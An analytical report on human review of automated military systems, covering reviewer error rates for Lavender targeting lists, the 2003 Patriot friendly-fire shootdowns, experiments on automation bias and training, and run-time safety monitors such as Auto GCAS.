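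In an example with invented numbers, software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A careful reviewer and a hurried one each check the whole list. Both reject 5% of the correct recommendations, but the careful reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones and the hurried reviewer catches 20%.

| | Careful reviewer | Hurried reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
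| Right recommendations rejected | 45 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Total approved | 895 | 935 |
| Wrong among those approved | 40 (4.5%) | 80 (8.6%) |

Both reviewers comply with a rule that a human must approve every target, but the hurried one approves twice as many wrong targets.

More generally, suppose that a share *e* of the recommendations is wrong, and that the reviewer rejects a share *c* of the wrong ones and a share *r* of the right ones. The share of approved targets that is wrong is then

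*e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)].

If *c* equals *r*, this reduces to *e*, so a reviewer who can't tell correct markings from wrong ones doesn't change the error rate. The check that B. described comes close to this for men whom Lavender had wrongly marked.

A good reviewer also can't fully make up for a worse list. If officers lower the threshold and 200 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the careful reviewer approves 840 targets, of which 80 (9.5%) are wrong. That is a higher error rate than the hurried reviewer's with the original list.

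One officer can approve 1,000 names in under six hours at 20 seconds each, but a careful review of half an hour each would take 500 hours. One of Abraham's sources defended the short reviews, saying that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant. B. added that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

B.'s point has some weight, because grief and anger can distort judgment. But B. is in effect claiming that the software made fewer mistakes than the officers would have. The army could have tested this by asking officers to judge the same sample without seeing the scores, but no such comparison appears in the officers' accounts. The time saved also has to be weighed against the harm a mistake could do. According to two sources, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, so a wrong approval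 could kill a family without killing any militant.

### How an army could check its reviewers

Review times are the easiest thing to record, because software can log when an officer opens a file and when they approve it. If the typical time were 20 seconds, a commander would know that officers were generally not reading the intelligence. Long times prove less, since an officer can leave a file open and do something else. B.'s figure of 20 seconds was his own estimate, and neither side has described a log of review times.

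In the example, the careful reviewer rejects 105 of the 1,000 recommendations and the hurried reviewer rejects 65. A rejection rate near zero would be a clear warning, but a higher rate does not prove that the review was careful. Someone who rejected 105 recommendations at random would match the careful reviewer's rate, and about 10% of the targets they approved would still be wrong. There are no public rejection rates for Lavender.

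Inserting known errors among the ordinary files measures reviewers' care better than their rejection rates do. Airport security services test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of fake weapons to the scans. A supervisor could mix in 20 files on people whom staff had firmly established to be civilians. On average, the careful reviewer would catch 12 and the hurried reviewer four. With a pass mark of eight, the careful reviewer would fail about 2% of the time and the hurried one would pass about 3% of the time, if the catches are independent. Telling the two apart as reliably by their rejection rates would take several hundred ordinary files.

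The test files would have to look real, and the system would have to block any strike based on a test file that an officer missed. None of the officers mentioned such tests, and the IDF did not describe any in its statement.

The army once had a way to compare approvals with outcomes. After strikes on individuals in earlier Gaza wars, intelligence staff checked whether the target had died and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. Abraham's sources said that the army kept this check for senior commanders but, to save time, abolished it for junior militants marked using AI. If so, it gave up the check for the strikes in which software had the largest role. The old check would not have been enough by itself, because it did not establish whether the dead man had been a militant. Investigators could have established that for a random sample of strikes.

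The IDF say they thoroughly examine exceptional incidents. That is useful, but it would not reveal the ordinary error rate, because a strike that kills a wrongly marked man at home looks like a success until someone investigates who he was. The military also points out that the law judges a commander's decision on the information available before the strike, not on its results. That is a fair standard for blame, but an army has to check the results of the last list to know whether to trust the next one.

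The officers reported one real assurance measure, the sample taken before the army adopted the lists. B. also recalled some early checks "to ensure that the machine didn't get confused". Both tested the software, not the people approving its recommendations.

Even with better approvals, commanders would still decide how many strikes to carry out and how many civilian deaths to permit. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a strongly critical analysis, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that accuracy is not the same as restraint, and that examining attacks one at a time reveals little about their combined effect. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets of all kinds in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. A perfect reviewer would have removed the wrongly identified people from Lavender's lists, but could still have approved a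 strike expected to kill 15 civilians along with one junior militant if the rules allowed it, so preventing such a strike would have required a stricter rule.

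## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: what operators were trained to do

Crews of the Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, may have a minute or less to decide whether to fire, whereas the officers who approved Lavender's targets could have spent longer on each one if their army had required it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed the three men flying them. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed the rules of engagement.

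Patriot's software compared the flight profile and other characteristics of each object on the radar with criteria that engineers had written, and did not use machine learning. In semi-automatic mode, a battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He thought the mode suited Safeguard but not Patriot, which operates in lower and more crowded airspace.

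In Iraq, the batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

### The Tornado engagement

Early on 23 March, a Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found.

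As the aircraft began to descend, its flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the battery's display showed such a missile coming straight at the crew. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, but received no answer. The battery could use Mode 4, the encrypted form of the signal, but had not received the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the equipment before the flight and found it working.

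The Patriot crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

The rules of engagement allowed the Patriot crew to fire in self-defence. According to the board, they had about one minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may have different starting points. The crew fired, and the missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing both men aboard instantly.

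US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The investigators found no negligence.

The British board named eight contributory factors without ranking them, but it was more confident about the effects of some than of others.

| Contributory factor | What the board concluded |
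|---|---|
| The Tornado's IFF did not answer | A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement |
| Doctrine and training encouraged early firing | After a delay, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed |
| The battery operated without full communications | With a wider picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft |
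| The battery had no Mode 1 codes | This made the accident more likely |
| The classification criteria were too broad | The Tornado's descent met them |
| The rules of engagement were not robust enough | They did not stop a crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft |
| Planners did not take Patriot positions into account | The Tornado might otherwise have taken a different route |
| Instructions on flying without IFF were misleading | This contributed to the accident |

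The Mode 1 codes might not have helped if the power failure had disabled all of the Tornado's IFF equipment. The board's firmest finding, on Mode 4, concerns a fault on the aircraft that the Patriot crew could not see or repair.

The board described the Patriot crew as fully trained. The Army had taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training had covered generic threats but had paid too little attention to the threats specific to Iraq and to recognising false alarms.

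### The F-16 and the F/A-18

A second incident involving a Patriot battery occurred on 24 March, according to the Associated Press (2003), or on 25 March, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software development and military accidents. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot, believing the radar belonged to an enemy missile system, fired a missile at it. The missile destroyed the radar, as FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* reported, but hurt nobody. Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them.

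After the loss of the Tornado, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thought commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

On 2 April, this precaution failed. Patriot's software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. *Machine Failing* explains that such "ghost tracks" could appear when Patriot radars near each other tracked the same aircraft. Two batteries mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Because interference between the radars could have misled both batteries, their agreement was less reassuring than it would normally be.

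To prepare for an attack, the tactical director, the officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the ballistic missile but found the F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

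An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after launch, because it believed he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or had forgotten it under pressure. He also argued that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. That may be too generous, because NBC News reported that investigators found violations of standard launch procedures. The public summary did not specify the violations, so it is hard to judge how much they mattered.

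### Why supervision is difficult

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to examine the accidents. He described the operators' difficulty as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley traced the problem to Patriot's design. Engineers automated what they could and left operators to deal with the rest, without establishing whether people could do it. The operator's job changed from controlling an engagement to supervising software and stepping in when it was wrong. People are poor at this even when they are trying hard. Few can stay alert for hours while nothing happens, and someone who has not been working on a problem needs time to understand it when an alarm sounds. Operators are also more likely to stop checking after long periods without an error.

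Supervising an automated system takes more expertise than people tend to expect, because the operator has to know how the software reaches its conclusions and when they are likely to be wrong. The Army assumed that automation would reduce the need for training. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use automatic mode. Crews then used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the apparent success made the Army overconfident. According to Hawley, it then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

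A requirement for "positive human control" had applied to automated missile defences for years, but nobody had clearly defined it. In Hawley's experience, officials could consider it met with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". This resembles the formal approval that Israeli officers described, but a Patriot crew also had very little time.

The Army had been warned about Patriot's problems. Operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but engineers did not fully fix the fault and trainers did not teach crews about it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate but never tested whether they could. There were also anecdotal reports of near misses in 1991. Hawley described the likely problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything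 that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, found similar neglect of the Mode 4 identification system. Mode 4 had performed badly in many exercises, and the panel was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a lasting repair. It also found that air-defence units did not share enough information and that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating was poorly suited to the war in Iraq.

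The mismatch arose partly because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. Even if the software mistook only one sortie in 20,500 for a missile, it would produce two false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so 18% of the alarms would be false. Of the 11 actual American Patriot engagements, two, also 18%, were against friendly aircraft. In a war with 900 enemy missiles and the same number of sorties, the same error rate would make only about 0.2% of alarms false.

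This calculation unrealistically treats every sortie as equally exposed to Patriot, and it counts only the mistakes that ended in a shot. It still helps explain why training crews to trust the software could make sense for the heavy missile attack the designers had in mind but be dangerous in Iraq. The crews needed to know how many friendly aircraft were flying for every missile they might face.

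### Would better training have prevented the deaths?

The British board found that if the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have stopped looking like a missile. This is the best evidence that practice with false alarms could have saved the aircraft. The rules, as the board described them, allowed the crew to fire but did not require them to fire at once. Such practice would have given them a reason to hesitate and perhaps to check with the neighbouring battery.

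*Machine Failing* argues that operators with more experience probably could not have reduced the risk much, because the identification problems left them with too little time and information to overrule the software. This objection is strong if the crew had ten seconds. It is weaker if they had a minute, because they only had to hold fire long enough for the object's path to change, not prove that it was friendly.

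Holding fire also carries a risk. If the symbol had been correct, the missile could have destroyed the battery's radar and killed some of its soldiers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better training led crews to hold fire on half of the false alarms but also on 5% of the real missiles. With two false alarms and nine missiles, the training would save one aircraft and let through about half a missile on average. With 900 missiles, it would still save one aircraft but let through 45. The training would have to teach crews to judge whether they were facing few missiles or many, since a general habit of caution could do more harm than good.

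In the F/A-18's case, training could have helped at a different point. Better training would not have prevented the false track, but a director who had practised with launchers on standby might have remembered that, in automatic mode, an order to make them ready could launch a missile. That is a poor design, though, and changing the controls would protect tired and inexperienced officers as well as good ones.

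Training probably had a realistic chance of preventing either shootdown, but the evidence does not show that it would have. A working IFF reply is the only remedy that the board said would certainly have prevented the Tornado shootdown. More hours of the existing training might have made matters worse by strengthening the crews' trust in the system. The Army's own board criticised "rote drills" and concluded that the Army should not entrust so deadly a weapon to soldiers with such limited training. Researchers can test the effect of training more directly in laboratory experiments, by giving some operators practice with errors and comparing them with operators who had none.

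### What changed afterwards

The quickest change was to procedure. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units' operations, required them to get its specific permission for every shot, even in self-defence. Patriot fired no more missiles in the campaign, but Iraq also launched no more ballistic missiles for it to stop, so the rule was never really tested. Hawley thought the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often no time to ask permission before a ballistic missile arrives. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

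The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) listed technical improvements. The Army added satellite radio at battalion level, which gave units better voice and data links to the headquarters that identified targets and authorised shots. It also changed the software to identify and classify objects better and to match tracks from different sensors.

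Engineers later added a control called Weapon Safe, described in Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When it is on, the system cannot engage a track until an operator explicitly consents. Making a launcher ready therefore no longer fires it, as it unexpectedly did for the tactical director. But an operator who believes a ballistic missile is coming may still consent, as the crews in 2003 might well have done.

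The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning be changed to detect every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out these recommendations. They seem to address the right problems, because the old check took place on the ground and the crew never learned that the equipment had failed.

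Training changed less than the equipment did. Trainers added scenarios resembling the 2003 accidents and taught operators how to query the software's classification. Hawley thought that perhaps the Army's most important reform was accepting that Patriot could be wrong. But training did not get much longer, and the Army still moved people to new jobs before they were truly proficient.

Crew certification had been part of the problem. Before the war, training focused on getting crews certified to join their unit's operational rotation, and crews earned certification largely by performing set drills. Hawley wanted them to show that they could handle difficult and unfamiliar situations. By 2017 he judged that the Army had only partly corrected its training standards, and he reported no new certification test that required this.

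His team showed that a different approach was feasible by working with the Army's air defence school to give soldiers from an operational Patriot unit repeated, structured practice under expert instructors. The results were positive, and Patriot units could later obtain the extra training equipment. However, the Army did little to adopt the method of instruction, which the team considered more important than the equipment.

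In 2006 the Army tested a software package meant to correct many of the faults exposed in Iraq, together with a new command centre for engagement decisions. Simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent", Hawley wrote. The test crews had received inadequate training, and the new software did not make up for it. The results can't show how well the software would have worked with expert operators. After a later test, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, J. Michael Gilmore, said that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

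Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Tests are a better guide to these mistakes than the number of real shootdowns, because shootdowns are rare and depend on how often Patriot is used. Even recent cases can be hard to interpret. After three American F-15s were lost over Kuwait in 2026, New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* left open whether a Kuwaiti fighter or a Patriot battery had shot them down.

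### What carries over to machine learning

The Tornado's misclassification came from criteria that an engineer could read and tighten. A machine-learning classifier derives its criteria from data, so developers usually cannot correct them by editing a line of code. They may have to retrain the model and test the new version. Trainers would then have to update the examples they show operators. Otherwise, crews would practise catching errors that the current model no longer makes.

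The difficulty of supervision does carry over, because it depends on the operator's task and the time available. So does the problem of false alarms when real targets are rare. A learned classifier that rarely mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one could still produce mostly false alarms on a road with thousands of civilian vehicles and a handful of military ones.

Patriot's IFF also shows how a safety check can mislead people when it fails. A friendly aircraft with broken IFF equipment sent no reply, just as an enemy missile would, and the missing reply helped the software misclassify it. A detector that warns operators about unfamiliar inputs to a learned model could fail in the same way if its silence could mean either "nothing unusual" or "not working". The RAF's remedy for its aircraft, regular testing in use and a separate warning of equipment failure, would also suit such a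 detector.

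## Experiments on trust in automated advice and the effect of training

The main recent experiments on military AI compared people who already differed in what they knew about AI, or compared soldiers with civilians. These comparisons help measure how often people follow bad advice, but they are weaker evidence on whether training would stop them. The most direct test of whether better training could have helped the Patriot crews would have been to train some operators and leave others untrained, which these experiments did not do.

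### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants used features such as the wings and tail to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds, in which they had seven or ten seconds and could see only part of the aircraft.

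In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In about one round in nine, they received no advice. The researchers described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested, and decided at random whether the advice would be right. The main measure was how often participants switched their answer, which they did in 23% of the rounds with advice.

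Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI from 0 to 1, based on factual knowledge, familiarity and experience. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those with somewhat higher scores, and 16% for those with the highest. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

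These differences are modest, and the low figure for the highest scores comes from few people. Three quarters of the scores were below about 0.31, and only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Switching is also right when the adviser is right, so the share of switches that were correct gives better evidence that knowledge helped. Among people who had done badly in practice, that share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. But the researchers measured background instead of assigning it, so they could not show that a course in AI would have the same effect.

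Describing the adviser as well tested raised switching by less than two percentage points. The effect is small, but the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the result is some evidence that official approval can encourage misplaced confidence.

### The same task at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. These estimates adjust for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and practice scores.

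The researchers think West Point's training probably contributed, but concede that they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were better at recognising aircraft, with 77% of their practice answers correct against 52% for the civilians, but neither AI background nor practice scores had a significant effect in the statistical model. The two groups differed in other ways too. The civilians came from nine countries and took part three years earlier, while the cadets were volunteers at one American academy who received a small amount of course credit.

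A cadet who resisted all advice would also avoid following wrong advice, so it matters whether the cadets also rejected good advice, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the easier AI rounds for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. These figures are hard to interpret because they appear to include rounds in which the participant was already right and the AI agreed. Only about half of the rounds had correct advice, so if those rounds were excluded, a figure of 45% of all rounds would mean that people rejected nine in ten good corrections.

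### Soldiers who did not defer to the software

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) found no significant effect of AI advice. They had 81 Australian officer cadets watch videos of a stranger near friendly troops and decide whether to shoot. Some videos had labels like those image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong.

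| Label on the video | Correct decisions, clear video (54 cadets) | Correct decisions, blurred video (27 cadets) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |

With the blurred video, the cadets did best when the labels were wrong, but this was probably chance. The 27 cadets made 324 decisions, or about 108 for each kind of label. The margin of error on the difference between two kinds of label is therefore at least 12 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed an effect large enough to matter in combat. The researchers had also warned the cadets that labels could be wrong. The researchers limit their conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel able to trust what they see.

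*Black Box Warfare*, by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

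This seems to conflict with what Israeli officers said about Lavender, but the conditions were different. The officers described approving dozens of names a day under a policy that let them adopt the software's lists, while participants in an experiment have no backlog of targets. The experiment also compared trust in two sources, which is different from the ability to catch errors, because someone can trust software less than a human analyst and still approve too many of its mistakes. Detailed information that makes people approve more of the software's recommendations is an improvement only if the additional approvals are correct.

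### Trained doctors and experienced radiologists

Medical experiments can measure mistakes more directly, because the researchers know the right diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

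The doctors who received some flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted gap of 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The course may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to test this, and trained doctors still scored much lower when some of the advice was flawed.

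Professional experience offers more protection. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
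|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so a test with only correct suggestions would have shown little of the benefit of experience. Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

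### Can civilians stand in for trained crews?

Horowitz and Kahn argued that there was no reason to expect the public to identify aircraft differently from the people who would do it in a real crisis. The West Point results make that doubtful. The 9,000 adults averaged 2.65 correct practice answers out of five, when guessing would give 2.5, so they had little reason to prefer their own answers to an adviser's.

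The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar problem in other research. Five of the nine studies that detected automation bias recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks and so rewards speed. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on work resembling their own. In most conditions of *AI Knows Best* (2025), people recruited online also followed wrong AI suggestions more than trained tutors did.

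Civilian volunteers probably make more errors than attentive professionals would. Their error rates may be closer to those of an overworked analyst, who also has reason to hurry, but a survey cannot reproduce the danger or the chain of command. Civilian experiments are still a cheap way to find out which displays or training methods are worth testing on crews. Cadets are more like crews than civilians are, although they haven't spent months using one system with the same team.

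### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing, even though developers often add them to help users notice mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with AI assistance. Doctors whose first answer was wrong accepted correct advice 34% of the time when it had no citation and 77% when it had one. But doctors whose first answer was right resisted wrong advice 92% of the time without a citation and only 35% with one. The cases with citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations might not explain the whole drop.

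In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, summarised in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that explanations raised people's confidence without raising their accuracy. A targeting program that attaches an intercepted message to each recommendation could have the same effect if the attachment reassures officers and they don't read it.

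*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting AI advice. People followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of trials with the simplest presentation and 66.9% with the most detailed. Those who saw the most detailed presentation did better because they followed the software more often, not because they were better at spotting its errors. Across all four groups, people overrode about 39% of the wrong recommendations and 28% of the correct ones. The published figures imply that the advice was correct about 75% of the time, so someone who always followed it would have outscored every group. If the software became much less accurate after fielding, the presentation that scored best could become the most harmful.

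Confidence scores have done better in some tests. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the software's confidence significantly improved people's reliance on it, while text and visual explanations did not. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 doctors who had received AI training. The half who saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be small.

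Three different language models produced the traffic-light ratings, so the warning did not come only from the model that had made the mistake. A military classifier that rates its own answers may give a high confidence rating to a wrong identification of a vehicle unlike any in its training data. That rating would encourage the crew to trust an answer they should check.

### Four kinds of training

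General AI literacy courses teach how models learn and why they make mistakes. They are cheap, and the same course can serve users of many systems, but the evidence that they reduce automation bias is weak. The doctors in Pakistan still followed bad advice after 20 hours of training, and AI background did not explain the cadets' results. Horowitz and Kahn's curve even suggests that a short course might bring complete beginners to the level of knowledge at which people rely on AI most, though this is speculative because their participants did not take a course.

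Practice on a particular system teaches a crew its weaknesses. The imaginary brigade's drone operators might learn that their software confuses trucks with armoured vehicles at dusk. They would also need practice without the software, since someone who cannot recognise a truck unaided would not notice the mistake. Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface* lists a 2025 thesis by Michael Brode that recommends training both with and without automation for this reason.

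The evidence for this kind of practice is mostly indirect. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants who got every practice round right switched their answers in 18% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that a higher level of training strongly protected against automation bias in a simulation, but the sample was very small, at 20 radiology residents. Both results concern skill at the task more than knowledge of a particular system.

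Instructors can also make the software fail deliberately during practice, so that crews experience its errors instead of only hearing that it might be wrong. This method has more direct support because researchers have tested it as a form of training. In a 2008 laboratory experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey taught 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training later did more to check its advice, though the training did not eliminate complacency. An armed force should repeat the experiment with its own crews before relying on the result.

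A crew that sees an inserted failure in every exercise may come to expect far too many failures and reject good advice. Instructors could include long runs of correct recommendations and score crews on both accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice.

Bansal and colleagues provided a good, though indirect, argument for refresher training after updates. They showed in 2019 that an update which makes software more accurate can make the person and the software less accurate as a team. This can happen if the new version makes mistakes in cases where users had learned to trust the old one. The finding does not show how much a refresher helps or how long it should be. A few examples of new errors might be enough for a small monthly update, while a replacement model could require a full exercise.

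Operators may also need refreshers when the software has not changed. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which endoscopists became worse at detecting abnormalities unaided after routinely working with AI. Using a system could erode the skill operators need to check it, so refreshers should include some work without it.

### Time pressure and rare errors

Training might still not help much in combat. Checking takes time, however well a crew knows the software, and a Patriot crew may have only seconds. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice. The experiment varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible, so it does not isolate the effect of time.

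Rare errors pose a different problem because operators tend to stop checking after long periods without one, as Hawley noted of Patriot. If software makes one wrong recommendation in 1,000 and an operator handles 50 a day, the operator will encounter an error about once every 20 days. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that experts can also stop checking.

More reliable software can still let through fewer errors, even if operators catch a smaller share of them. Suppose an operator catches 60% of the errors of a system that is wrong ten times in 1,000 recommendations, but only 20% of the errors of one that is wrong once in 1,000. The first system lets through four errors per 1,000 recommendations, and the second lets through 0.8. It would still be a mistake to rely on the operator to catch most of the errors the more reliable system makes.

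The usual reply is that an armed force has to change the work as well as the training. Commanders can limit how many recommendations each person reviews and how long a shift lasts. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* studied people who searched for undersea threats using software that marked possible targets. The marks did not improve detection when participants were alert, and tired participants were more confident in their false alarms. Tired operators may therefore see no need for a second opinion, so a fixed limit on shift length is safer than asking them to report when they are tired.

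Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong Will Our Leaders Know* describes research in which flight crews with automated cues followed incorrect cues more often, and talked less before deciding, than crews with paper checklists. Hiding the software's recommendation until the operator has recorded a judgment might help. Horowitz and Kahn's participants had to record a judgment before seeing the advice, which may have made them less dependent on it than users who see the recommendation from the start.

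Recording a judgment first is practical for an analyst who can spend half an hour on a target, but it would use up much of an air-defence crew's time. The less time a crew has, the more its safety depends on what the software can do without the crew's input.

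## Automatic safety limits in military aircraft

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how his instructor, in another aircraft, ordered him three times over the radio to recover, while an automatic voice in the cockpit told him to pull up. The unconscious pilot could not obey either instruction, but at about the time of the third call the aircraft automatically rolled upright and began to pull out of the dive, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

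The US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a run-time monitor that can take control of the aircraft, on F-16s since late 2014. Training and better displays help only an operator who is awake and has time to think, but Auto GCAS requires no action from the pilot in the last few seconds before a crash.

### The parts of a run-time monitor

The design that Hobbs and colleagues describe has four parts:

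- A complex controller flies the aircraft. In an ordinary F-16 this is the pilot. In the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses for experiments, it can be an AI program.
- A simple monitor keeps working out whether the aircraft can still avoid the hazard.
- A backup manoeuvre takes the aircraft to safety. Auto GCAS rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
- A switch lets the controller's commands through until further delay would be dangerous, then substitutes the backup manoeuvre.

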